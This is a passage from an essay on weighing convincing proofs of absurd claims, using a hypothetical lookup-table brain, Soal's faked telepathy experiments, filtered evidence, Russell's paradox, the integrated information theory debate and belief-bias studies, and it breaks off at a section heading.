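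You can then look for a step that would also prove things you know are false, as cancelling zeros does. The team let you browse a duplicate of the device, and every entry you opened contained a sensible reply. The team concluded that the device stores a reply to every possible history. But you would see the same thing if a program could work out each entry when you opened it. The same step would therefore prove that any sufficiently good program is a lookup table. Reading more entries won't fix this, because at one per second you would read only about 30 million in a year, a negligible share of such a large table.

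The next check is for another laboratory to repeat the analysis from the raw data with its own software. If it borrows the team's code, it may inherit the team's mistakes, as lean4lean inherited Lean's. The laboratories should compare detailed findings as well as conclusions, because two groups that both expect to find a table can agree and both be wrong. For example, each could independently work out where, among billions of locations, the device keeps the reply you gave at 10.42 this morning. If they made different mistakes, they would be very unlikely to arrive at the same location.

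The last thing to check is how the measurements support the premises. A proof assistant can't do this, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from what someone has typed in. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed the proof assistant Lean and several checkers that other people had built, while mathematicians were still arguing about whether it answered the original question.

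The hospital team's premises go well beyond what its instruments record. A scanner picks up signals, but someone has to interpret a pattern of signals as a storage device and the device's contents as replies. The claim that nothing else in your head does any processing is even harder to support, because the team would have to rule out every other part of your brain. The team also still has to show that the device is linked to your muscles.

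You can test that link directly. The team printed your words before you spoke, so it must be able to tell which entry you will use next. Someone from outside the team could open that entry in the device in your head and change one word, say "oven" to "kettle", without telling you. If you still say "oven", that entry does not control your speech. If you say "kettle", the device affects what you say, but you would still need to find out whether it looks up the rest of the sentence or works it out.

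## Look for deception

If the hospital team simply misread its scans, a second laboratory has a fair chance of noticing, because nobody designed the mistake to escape a second check. But a deceiver who expects a second laboratory will prepare data that it would accept. If you are being deceived, someone has arranged the evidence to convince you whether or not you are a lookup table.

This possibility undermines the calculation that the proof is probably right, because that calculation treated the five expert checks as independent. If a deceiver built the proof to satisfy experts, then once one expert approves it, the next almost certainly will too, even if the experts never speak to each other.

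### A limit on the likelihood ratio

Suppose that, if you are not a table, there is one chance in a million that the team is deceiving you and can pass every check you will make. Call this probability d. Let e be the probability that the proof has some other fault, such as an honest mistake or a clumsy trick, that has got past all the checks so far. If the team would convince you with probability 0.5 if you were a table, as before, then:

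likelihood ratio = 0.5 / (e + d) ≤ 0.5 / 10^-6 = 5 × 10^5

Further checks make e smaller but leave d unchanged, so the ratio can never exceed 500,000. With prior odds of 10^-12:

posterior odds ≤ 10^-12 × 5 × 10^5 = 5 × 10^-7

These odds stay at 1 to 2,000,000 no matter how many checks succeed. The table below starts from a false-proof rate of 10^-3 in both columns and assumes each check catches 99 per cent of the other faults.

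| Checks passed | Odds without such a deceiver | Odds with a possible deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-8 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^-6 | 4.5 × 10^-7 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 5 | 5 to 1 | 5 × 10^-7 |

Among 10^15 people in your position, about 500 are tables with a convincing proof, and about a billion face a deceiver of this kind. More checks of the same sort can't separate the 500 from the billion, because the proof passes them in both cases.

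Successful checks change which fault you should suspect. At the start, other faults are about 1,000 times as likely as a deceiver who can pass every check. Three successful checks reverse those odds. So the more checks the proof passes, the more you should suspect the team of deception.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a real case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book *Probability Theory*. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer, tested whether Gloria Stewart could tell by telepathy which of five cards was the target. Chance alone would give an average of 20 per cent, or 7,420 hits in 37,100 guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410 hits, or 25.4 per cent, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

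The probability of getting exactly this score by chance is:

C(37,100, 9,410) × 0.2^9,410 × 0.8^27,690 ≈ 10^-139

where C(37,100, 9,410) is the number of ways to arrange the hits among the guesses. Any exact score is fairly improbable in such a long series, so Jaynes compared this figure with the probability of the same score if Stewart really could guess right 25.36 per cent of the time. That is about 0.005. The scores therefore favour telepathy over chance by a factor of roughly 10^136.

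Jaynes's prior odds for telepathy were about 10^-10. He chose them using a method of I. J. Good's, which he presents in the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012). The method is to imagine that chance and telepathy are the only explanations, ask what result would leave you undecided, and work backwards to your prior. If those were the only explanations, Soal's data would have raised Jaynes's odds to 10^126.

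But there were others. Someone might have kept careless records, or Stewart might have used a small mirror. Soal might have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the honest slips, and thought that one could list perhaps a hundred of them. Let T, C and D be the priors of telepathy, chance and deception, and let L_T, L_C and L_D be the probabilities of the reported scores under each. Then:

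P(telepathy | scores) = T × L_T / (T × L_T + C × L_C + D × L_D)

The chance term is negligible because L_C is so small. If the scores are about as likely under deception as under telepathy, L_T and L_D cancel, leaving T / (T + D). Jaynes didn't put a number on D, but he thought each possible deception was more likely than telepathy. If D is one in a thousand, the scores raise the probability of telepathy from 10^-10 to 10^-7, and that of deception from one in a thousand to near certainty.

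Collecting more data wouldn't have helped Soal show that Stewart was telepathic. At her rate of success, about 1,600 guesses are enough to make chance a thousand times less probable than deception. The other 35,000 add almost nothing, because a cheat would be as likely as a telepath to produce them.

Jaynes exaggerated slightly when he wrote that reports of sensational data defeat their own purpose. He noted that Laplace had said much the same about people who tell of miracles. In the calculation above, the scores make telepathy a thousand times more probable than before, though still very improbable. They would lower its probability only if a deceiver were over a thousand times as likely as a real telepath to produce them.

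Soal did cheat. The statistician Betty Markwick published the decisive evidence in 1978, but it came from his earlier tests of Basil Shackleton. She found that Soal's lists of targets reused sequences of up to 25 digits, sometimes with extra digits inserted. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, the extra digits almost always matched Shackleton's guesses.

Her 1978 paper therefore provided evidence of fraud in the Stewart tests but did not prove it. From 2000, Markwick and Donald West examined the physical records of those tests. Most of the score sheets were rewritten copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the few originals, some of the digits that produced hits had odd ink or alignment.

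The Shackleton tests had seemed unusually secure. Witnesses attended, and after each session they watched someone copy the score sheets by hand and post the copies to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. The copies would have exposed any later change to the originals, but if Soal changed the figures during the session, Broad received the changed figures. Soal later said he had lost the originals on a train, and Markwick discovered the fraud from Broad's copies.

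### Can deception explain everything?

A sceptic could call any evidence fake, but then nobody could persuade them of a surprising truth. Jaynes gives the example of meteorites, which educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study.

A deception hypothesis needs its own prior and predictions, like any other hypothesis. Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*, describes how Soal's critics met this requirement. In 1955 G. R. Price showed that Soal could have faked the Shackleton results if two other participants had helped him. This requires three dishonest people, so its prior is lower than that of a trick Soal could do alone. C. E. M. Hansel suggested that the person looking at the cards had secretly switched them. That would have needed only one accomplice in each session, but Soal showed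 that it couldn't account for all the results.

A participant called Gretl Albert made a more specific accusation, that she had seen Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. If she was right, there should have been too many hits on 4s and 5s in the session she attended. Scott and P. Haskell found strong statistical evidence of such changes in three of the 40 sessions, including hers. The changes could account for all of Shackleton's success in those three. Because Albert's accusation could have failed this test, passing it gave the accusation a great deal of support, much more than it would have given the vaguer claim that Soal cheated somehow.

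The same discipline applies to the hospital team. The probability d covers only deceivers who could pass the checks you have made. Far more people could doctor a scan than could also doctor one at a clinic you picked by throwing dice. If you make a new kind of check that only 1 in 100 of the deceivers could pass, d falls from 10^-6 to 10^-8, and the limit on the posterior odds rises from 5 × 10^-7 to 5 × 10^-5. You can't keep d at one in a million by assuming the deceiver has whatever new skill the latest result requires.

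Jaynes had himself been suspected of deception. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for finding the frequencies in signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought colleagues would have believed a claimed improvement of 50 per cent at once, but they found it easier to believe that he and Bretthorst were charlatans. The two men gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on any data they chose, and it won acceptance. A fraud can easily prepare one impressive example, but would have trouble with data chosen by someone else.

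### Arguments chosen to persuade

Someone can mislead you without forging anything. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. Every sign may be genuine, but he chose his conclusion before considering any of them, so the conclusion itself is evidence only of who paid more.

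The sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, takes up the case where the arguer may state only truths but needn't tell you everything. What he leaves out can matter more than what he tells you. Say you know that there are twenty independent signs, each of which favours the right box 60 per cent of the time. The arguer lists eight that favour box B. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so together they seem to multiply the odds by 1.5^8, or about 26. But he would have mentioned any others that helped him, so the remaining twelve must favour box A:

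1.5^8 / 1.5^12 = 1.5^-4 ≈ 0.2

If someone gives you a weak argument but would have used a stronger one if they had it, you have reason to think there isn't a stronger one. For example, after hearing eight true facts in favour of box B, you should cut the odds that it contains the diamond to a fifth of what they were. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes the same effect in a statistical model.

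You therefore need to know how the team decides what to show you. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* illustrates this with a game show that hides money behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, you should switch to door 3, which is now twice as likely as door 1 to have the money. If he opens a door only when you have already picked the one with the money, you would see the same thing but should stay with door 1.

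In the hospital, you saw one printout that matched your words. If the team would have blamed a wrong printout on a technical fault and invited you to try again, you should allow for failures you might not have heard about. You should also ask for the scans the team chose not to show you.

Scott Alexander considers a more drastic response in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and he went back and forth like this for several rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence. Their theories contradicted one another, so he must have been finding false arguments convincing. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and ignore arguments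 against it, even ones he can't refute.

Alexander argues that if false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, then hearing a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so you should keep your prior. He limits this policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never adopt it, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

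The ratio of 1 is the weak point. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) observes that a convincing case is normally some evidence, because it is usually hard to make one for something false. If you are easily convinced of falsehoods, you are convinced by the wrong things. For the hospital team, 0.5 and 10^-3 give a ratio of 500, which assumes that you would see through all but one in a thousand attempts to deceive you. If the team could convince half the people it approached, whatever was in their heads, the ratio would be 1 and Alexander's policy would be exactly right.

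You can estimate your own gullibility the way Alexander did. You could ask another group to argue, from the same kinds of scans and demonstrations, that a distant operator is steering you by radio. If you find that case just as convincing, at least one of the two is wrong, because a GLUT in your head and a distant operator can't both be controlling what you do.

Yudkowsky warns that people can abuse these ideas by dismissing anyone they disagree with as a clever arguer. In his example, even the cleverest arguer might truthfully say that the sun is shining when it is daytime. The team's wish to persuade you makes the evidence it selected less valuable, but it doesn't affect a measurement you make yourself.

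### Questions for the hospital team

The team might want fame or money, or might be playing a joke. It might also be running a psychology experiment on how people react to a proof of something absurd. Faking a proof for any of these reasons would be far easier than building a lookup table.

Being unable to think of a motive is only weak evidence against deception. Before his successes, Soal had collected over 120,000 guesses with no sign of telepathy and had scorned an American researcher who claimed to have found it. He seemed very unlikely to fake a positive result. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* still leaves open whether he wanted recognition or was trying to convince others of something he believed.

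Who controlled the equipment matters more. Soal prepared the lists of targets himself, so he could have left digits that were easy to change later. In the hospital, the team owns the scanner, the software and the duplicate device, and you have only its word that the images are of your head. If the scanner uses X-rays rather than magnets, you could secretly put a coin in your mouth before the next scan and see whether it appears.

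The sealed printout is convincing only if someone sealed it before you spoke and nobody touched it afterwards. An assistant with a hidden microphone could have typed your words on a second sheet and swapped it for the first while you were talking. To prevent this, you could sign the envelope across the seal and put it in your pocket before you say anything.

You can also bring dice, throw them and read out the result. A GLUT has an entry for each number you might see but no information about which number will come up, so an honest team couldn't have printed that number beforehand. A correct printout would be evidence of a trick. In a fairer demonstration, the team would seal a prediction for every possible throw, and you would use the dice to choose which question someone asks you.

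If a good guesser could predict your reply to such a question 1 time in 20, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row would be 20^-10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Ten correct predictions therefore practically rule out guessing, but not deception, since someone who can swap the sheets can fake ten correct predictions as easily as one.

The most informative question is probably whether you may choose the test. Soal mostly refused to let other people test Shackleton, and said of the Stewart experiments that he preferred an atmosphere free from suspicion. Stewart scored at chance when an American researcher tested her, though by then she had reportedly lost her powers. *The flawed Turing test* recommends varying the tests given to a machine and keeping them secret from its designers, so that they can't prepare. This also works against human deceivers. A refusal keeps d high, though it doesn't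 prove fraud, since a scanner may be fragile or expensive.

### Tests an accomplice could still defeat

Some of these precautions fail if one more person is secretly helping the team. A sealed envelope doesn't protect you from someone who is left alone with it. In one of Soal's experiments, Stewart wrote down her guesses in Antwerp and posted them to Soal, who took the envelopes, apparently unopened, to his colleague Frederick Bateman for checking. Soal could have steamed them open and rearranged the pencilled codes on his own sheets to fit her guesses. If the friend who holds your envelope is helping the team, your signature may not help much either.

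An accomplice might also use a signal that you can't detect. In the 1950s Soal tested two thirteen-year-old cousins from Wales, who scored well from the start. One boy was later found to be signalling to the other by coughing and creaking his chair, but Soal went on with the tests. Scott later showed that a boy could have signalled with a whistle under his shirt, pitched too high for adults to hear. When the BBC recorded a session to look for such sounds, it found no signals and no telepathy, but the boys knew what the recording was for. The cousins always insisted that they were genuine, and nobody has settled the matter.

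If you browse the duplicate device, a hidden person could write sensible replies as you open the entries, like the small person Block described inside a fake machine. You could rule out a human writer by asking for 10,000 randomly chosen entries within a second, but a program might still write replies that fast.

The test in which an outsider changes "oven" to "kettle" in the device in your head could also be faked. A dishonest outsider could wait until you had spoken and then claim to have typed whatever word you used. To prevent this, the outsider should choose the new word with dice, write it down and give it to a second person before you speak. To fake the result, the team would then have to recruit both people or find a way to make you say a word it didn't choose.

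If you get a repeat scan, the clinic the team recommends could be its accomplice. You can instead list 200 clinics and throw dice to pick one. A deceiver who has bribed two of them has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling your scan, and a 1 in a million chance of controlling three scans picked this way. But picking clinics at random doesn't help if someone hid a dummy device in your head during an operation, because even an honest clinic would find it.

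## Decide when the strong belief should give way

If the hospital team's proof passes every check you can devise, you will have to choose between a belief you have always held and an argument you can't fault. People were right to keep their beliefs when faced with Nelson's proof and the proof that 1 = 2. But in June 1902 the logician Gottlob Frege received a correct derivation of a contradiction, and he accepted it within a week.

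### Two contradictions that were real

Frege had worked for more than twenty years on deriving arithmetic from logic alone. The second volume of his system was already at the printer's when Bertrand Russell wrote to him. The trouble came from Frege's fifth axiom, Basic Law V, which guarantees that every condition has a class, the collection of exactly those things that meet it. The condition of being a spoon has the class of all spoons. That class does not belong to itself, because it isn't a spoon. Russell's contradiction takes only a few lines:

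1. Take the condition of being a class that does not belong to itself, and call its class R.
2. A class x therefore belongs to R exactly when x does not belong to x.
3. R is a class too, so put R in place of x.
4. R belongs to R exactly when R does not belong to R.

R belongs to itself if and only if it doesn't.

Frege replied six days later that the discovery had shaken the basis on which he meant to build arithmetic. Anyone could check Russell's steps in a minute, so a hidden error was unlikely. Frege had also been less sure of Law V than of his other axioms, and had written in his first volume that it was the one place where he expected a dispute. He added an appendix with a weaker version of the law, but later logicians derived a contradiction from that too.

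The contradiction meant that Frege's system could prove 2 + 2 = 5, and people concluded that the system was faulty. Nobody gave up arithmetic. Logicians later noticed that Frege had needed Law V for little more than deriving the principle that two collections, such as forks and knives, are equal in number exactly when you can pair them off with none left over. That principle and the rest of his logic are enough to derive Peano's axioms, and this combination is consistent if a standard version of arithmetic is.

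Something similar happened to the logician Per Martin-Löf. In 1971 he proposed a type theory, a formal language in which every object has a type, such as "number" or "pair of numbers". He included a type of all types, which was therefore its own type. The logician Jean-Yves Girard showed that this leads to a contradiction.

Girard's argument concerns orderings in which you can't keep stepping down forever. All such orderings can themselves be ranked, with one below another if it fits inside the part of the other that lies below some member. You can't step down this ranking forever either, so it is one of the orderings it ranks. But every ordering fits inside the part of the ranking below its own place. This includes the ranking itself, so the ranking is below itself, and you could step down from it to itself forever.

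Martin-Löf's paper included a proof that would have ruled out any contradiction, but that proof apparently also relied on a type of all types. He replaced that type with universes, which are collections of types that do not contain themselves, and kept most of the theory. The proof assistants Coq and Lean still use a hierarchy of universes.

### What a valid argument forces you to do

A valid argument shows only that you can't consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion. You can either accept the conclusion or give up a premise. Frege gave up a premise because the alternative was to accept a contradiction.

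The philosopher Ernest Adams studied a numerical form of this rule. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several premises is false is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So:

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + P(premise 2 false) + …

If you are 95 per cent sure of each of three premises, you have to be at least 85 per cent sure of the conclusion.

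You can also use the rule in reverse. Suppose the hospital team argues from three premises: the images show the inside of your head, the device in them holds a reply to every possible history, and nothing else in your head does any processing. If you give the conclusion a probability of 10^-12, your doubts about the premises must add up to at least 1 − 10^-12, so at least one premise must have a chance of about one in three or more of being false.

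You should be able to name a premise that you doubt this much, even if you haven't found the team's mistake. The second premise is the obvious choice, since the size argument is a direct objection to it. If you examined each premise and were confident of all three, you would have to raise your probability for the conclusion.

### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The philosopher G. E. Moore famously rejected a premise rather than accept the sceptic's conclusion. A sceptic might argue that you can't know you are holding a pencil unless you know you aren't dreaming, that you don't know you aren't dreaming, and that you therefore don't know you are holding a pencil. Moore replied that he did know he was holding a pencil, so one of the sceptic's premises had to be false. He thought it more certain that he knew this than that the premises were all true.

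The worry is that anyone could reject any argument this way. A contemporary of Copernicus could have said that he knew the Earth stood still, so one of Copernicus's premises had to be false. He might have been as sure of this as Moore was about the pencil.

Moore's reply is most reasonable when the other side offers only a general principle. The sceptic has no evidence that you are dreaming now, only a theory of what knowledge requires, and you may well be surer of the pencil than of any such theory. But the case for a moving Earth eventually included particular observations. In 1729 the astronomer James Bradley reported that the stars appear to shift slightly over the year, in step with the changing direction of the Earth's motion. After that, anyone who insisted that the Earth stood still needed another explanation for the shifts.

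The hospital team has particular observations too, so you can't dismiss those observations just by saying you know you aren't a table. You can still reject a premise, but you should base that on the size and origin arguments, which the team can inspect and try to answer.

### When one side accepts the absurd consequence

People can agree that a theory has a certain consequence and still disagree about whether the consequence refutes the theory. Aaronson and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi disagreed in this way in 2014 over Tononi's integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi).

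Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, explains Φ roughly as follows. Divide a system into two parts, A and B. Hold B's inputs at their actual values, feed random inputs to A, and measure how unpredictable B's outputs become. Call the result EI(A→B), and do the same in the other direction. Then:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A system's Φ is the value of this sum for the division where the two parts affect each other least, after adjusting for their sizes. If you can split a system into two parts that don't affect each other at all, its Φ is zero.

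Aaronson calculated Φ for a device that does nothing except multiply a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix. Error-correcting codes for DVDs use much the same operation. If each number can take p values, a suitable matrix gives:

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

This is half of all the information in the list. If n is about 10^14, Φ would be larger than any plausible value for a human brain, so the theory would imply that this device is more conscious than you are. Aaronson took this as a refutation of the theory.

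Tononi accepted the consequence and went further, saying that even a large square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. He pointed out that people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth, and argued that we should test a theory against facts, not intuitions. Aaronson quotes and answers this reply in *Giulio Tononi and Me*.

Aaronson answered that this gets the order wrong when nobody has yet agreed on what a word means. If a new thermometer shows boiling water as colder than ice, we replace the thermometer, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks we likewise start from clear cases, such as conscious people and unconscious walls, and use them to judge a definition of consciousness.

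*Consciousness* (2014), an account of the theory, describes its axioms as self-evident truths about consciousness. But Aaronson, much like Moore, said he was far more confident that you and he are conscious and his toaster is not than he was of any postulate Tononi derives from those axioms.

A commenter on Aaronson's post found a weakness in the comparison with heat. We can feel the heat of many things, but each of us observes consciousness directly in only one kind of system. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might think it obvious that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed, and replied that his argument was about the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence.

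The kettle makes Aaronson's certainty about the grid less secure than his certainty about ice, but it isn't evidence for Tononi's theory. Tononi drew some evidence from the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cortex, but surgeons can remove it with hardly any effect on consciousness. He argued that its wiring is poorly suited to integrating information, as the theory would predict for a region that contributes so little to consciousness.

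Aaronson objected that Tononi was using a double standard. If we can't rely on common sense to say that a grid is unconscious, we can't rely on it to say that the cerebellum is either, since the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness. Another commenter replied that Tononi needs only the claim that the cerebellum doesn't contribute to *our* consciousness, which people can report on. That is a fair defence of the evidence, but it limits what the evidence supports, because people can't report on the consciousness of anything outside their own heads, including grids.

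Tononi also asked readers to look at a blank screen. They would be aware of countless locations, each at some distance and direction from the others, and he thought only a grid-like mechanism could account for this. Aaronson replied that a rope also has an order from end to end, and asked why that shouldn't count in favour of a row of gates being conscious. Yet by his reckoning, Φ stays tiny for a row.

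Supporters have since developed the argument about space. *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes the theory's ability to explain how spatial experience may arise from grid-like networks of neurons as a notable achievement. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) derives a one-dimensional space from a one-dimensional grid, which partly answers the question about the rope. If the account fits the visual cortex, that would be a reason to take the theory more seriously as a theory of brains. But to accept that the grid is conscious, you would also have to trust the theory where nobody can test it, and Aaronson can reasonably refuse to do that.

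The team's claim about you, by contrast, can be checked by opening your skull and looking for a lookup table, whatever you think about whether one could be conscious.

### Four earplugs

In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Yudkowsky describes what would persuade him to give up a belief as secure as 2 + 2 = 4. He imagines getting up one morning, putting two earplugs beside two others and finding three, although none has vanished. When he pictures the sum in his head, he also gets three. Taking two from three leaves two, and he can't get four without an extra earplug appearing from nowhere. He finds the same sum on his pocket calculator, on Google and in his copy of *1984*, which leaves his memory as the only evidence for four.

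He would then wonder how he had ever believed that 2 + 2 = 4. Perhaps a fault in his brain had raised every remembered sum by one, or someone had tampered with his memory. He would be very confused, but he thinks he would believe that 2 + 2 = 3, because his evidence would come from observation, imagination and other people, the same sources that now convince him the answer is 4.

An objection is that none of this would be evidence about the integers. Missing earplugs would show something strange about earplugs, as two drops of water that merge into one show something about water. The sum itself follows from two rules of Peano arithmetic. Write S for "the number after", so that 2 is S(S(0)). Adding 0 changes nothing, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then:

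2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

If someone who knows these rules gets 3, he has either made a slip or begun to talk about something else.

Yudkowsky's own details support this objection. If every sum is one lower than we remember, then 2 + 2 = 3, 2 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 1. These sums are consistent because they are ordinary addition with each number written as the next one up. "2 + 2 = 3" is a new way to write 1 + 1 = 2, and "1" now means zero. Someone who adopted this system wouldn't have discovered that arithmetic was wrong.

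The objection is right about the integers, and Yudkowsky already grants that he can't conceive of a situation in which 2 + 2 = 4 would be false. But his claim is about beliefs, and your belief that 2 + 2 = 4 depends on a brain that could go wrong. The objection doesn't protect you against that. If your brain went wrong in the right way, you would find the derivation of 3 as obvious as you now find the derivation of 4.

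The three sources in his story are also less independent than they look, because they all reach him through the same brain. A single fault in how he handles small numbers could affect how he counts earplugs, pictures them and reads a calculator. Before giving up his belief that 2 + 2 = 4, he would do better to look for evidence that is unlikely to come from such a fault.

### Kripke's paradox about ignoring evidence

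Saul Kripke found an argument, published in Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973), that seems to show you should never change your mind about anything you know. Suppose you know that your train leaves at 9.40. If it does, any evidence that it leaves at another time is misleading. You therefore know that all such evidence is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore evidence you know is misleading. So you can decide now to ignore the station staff if they tell you a different time.

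Harman answered that new evidence can make you lose the knowledge that entitled you to ignore it. Before you reach the station, you know that the train leaves at 9.40. When you hear an announcement that it now leaves at 9.20, you lose that knowledge, so you no longer know that the announcement is misleading.

Suppose that you are 98 per cent sure of 9.40 and that the only alternative is a change to 9.20. If the train has changed, you will hear an announcement of 9.20 with probability 0.9. If it hasn't, you will hear one by mistake with probability 0.001. Now consider the statement "if I hear an announcement of 9.20, it will be misleading", understood as ruling out only a correct announcement. Its probability beforehand is:

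1 − 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.982

Once you have heard the announcement, the probability that it is misleading is:

(0.98 × 0.001) / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

You were 98 per cent sure of the statement mainly because you didn't expect any announcement, so you can't rely on the statement after you hear one.

You can, however, be justified in expecting to reject some kinds of evidence. By the earlier calculation, if the hospital team showed you a convincing proof, the odds that you are a lookup table would still be only 5 × 10^-10. That figure already accounts for the proof, so seeing it doesn't undermine your reason for disbelief. But the figure applies only to the kind of proof that would appear as often as you assumed if the claim were false. If the team produced something much harder to fake or get wrong, you would have to recalculate, whereas Kripke's dogmatist decides in advance to ignore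 all contrary evidence.

### Students who judged by belief, and students who trusted a calculator

In experiments, some people let their beliefs interfere with how they judged an argument, and others accepted a machine's answer that they could easily have known was wrong.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed, on the assumption that everything in the passage was true. One of the arguments was:

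- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

This argument is valid, though its conclusion is hard to believe. Other arguments were invalid but had believable conclusions, such as "Some addictive things are not cigarettes." The table shows the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
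|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted a believable conclusion just as often when it didn't follow as when it did. The researchers rewrote the instructions for the third experiment to stress that only what followed logically should count, but students still answered correctly only 43 per cent of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97 per cent when they agreed. A more recent study of patients, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, used a short test of the same kind and found 55 and 99 per cent. *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning* also found that believability and validity interacted, but accuracy differed less overall, at 70 per cent for believable material and 63 per cent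 for unbelievable material.

One explanation Evans and colleagues considered is that people check an argument's logic only when they disagree with its conclusion. Psychologists still dispute the details. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a challenge to the idea that beliefs change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The apparent difference may come from the statistical methods researchers have used.

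It is reasonable to doubt that some cigarettes are not addictive. The mistake is to say that the conclusion doesn't follow, rather than that a premise is false. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* argues that the contrast between logic and belief is unnecessary once logic covers degrees of belief. Under Adams's rule, for instance, a low probability for the conclusion is a good reason to lower your confidence in the premises. But the students were told to assume the premises, so the rule doesn't excuse their mistake. If you conclude from your disbelief that the hospital team's reasoning is invalid, you may miss the false premise.

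In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) found students who trusted a calculator too much. The on-screen calculator secretly added 15 per cent to the answers to two of six problems. In one, it gave the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 as 60 instead of 52. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the calculation again or entered the correct answer instead of the calculator's. Among those who used the calculator, only 20 out of 94 were suspicious of this answer, and only 8 out of 109 were suspicious when it gave 6,766 divided by 12 as 648 instead of about 564.

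In a second study of 120 students, the calculator added 120 per cent, which made the grandmother 114, and 53 out of 87 were suspicious. When it displayed 3.45 for 0.5 times 0.9, only 26 out of 99 were suspicious, although half of a number less than 1 can't be more than 1. Students who were better with numbers noticed more of the errors, as did those who were given the sums as stories about grandmothers and tuition fees instead of bare figures. In a third study, the chance of a gift card improved students' scores in general but didn't make them more suspicious of the calculator.

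Most of the students could presumably have said, if asked beforehand, that a woman born in the 1940s would be about fifty in 1994. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it. You can avoid this mistake with the hospital team by writing down, before the next demonstration, what you expect to see if you are a lookup table and what you expect if you aren't. The note would also make it harder to dismiss the test as meaningless after an unwelcome result, as the students in the 1983 experiments did.

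### Signs that you should yield

Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, and the evidence that persuaded people illustrates three good reasons to give up a strong belief.

The evidence that the Earth moves came from independent observations. The shift Bradley saw in the stars showed that the Earth moves round the Sun. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel found that a nearby star changed position against more distant ones as the Earth went round. Léon Foucault's pendulum of 1851 gave separate evidence that the Earth also spins. A mistake in Bradley's telescope couldn't have affected the pendulum. In mathematics, logicians trust the idea of a computable function partly because Turing's imaginary machines and Alonzo Church's very different lambda calculus define the same functions. Aaronson agreed with a commenter that such convergence is excellent evidence that a concept is sound, and complained that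 Φ has nothing comparable.

The new view also explained why the old one had seemed right. People believed that the Earth stood still largely because they couldn't feel it move. Galileo pointed out that if you shut yourself in a cabin on a smoothly sailing ship, you can't feel that move either. In terms of likelihood ratios:

P(no feeling of motion | Earth moves) / P(no feeling of motion | Earth still) ≈ 1

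Once you accept this, the fact that we don't feel the Earth move no longer counts against Copernicus. Similarly, Law V seemed true before Russell's discovery because people had tried it on classes such as spoons, where it causes no trouble.

Finally, the new view predicted something that the old one ruled out. Nearby stars must change position slightly over the year if the Earth moves round the Sun, but they shouldn't if it stands still and the stars simply circle it. Astronomers had looked for this effect for centuries and had sometimes taken their failure to find it as evidence against Copernicus, so when Bessel found it, no one could object that the Copernican theory would have fit any result.

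A false theory could occasionally have all three of these advantages, as the earplugs show, but it would be much less likely to.

### The same signs in your case

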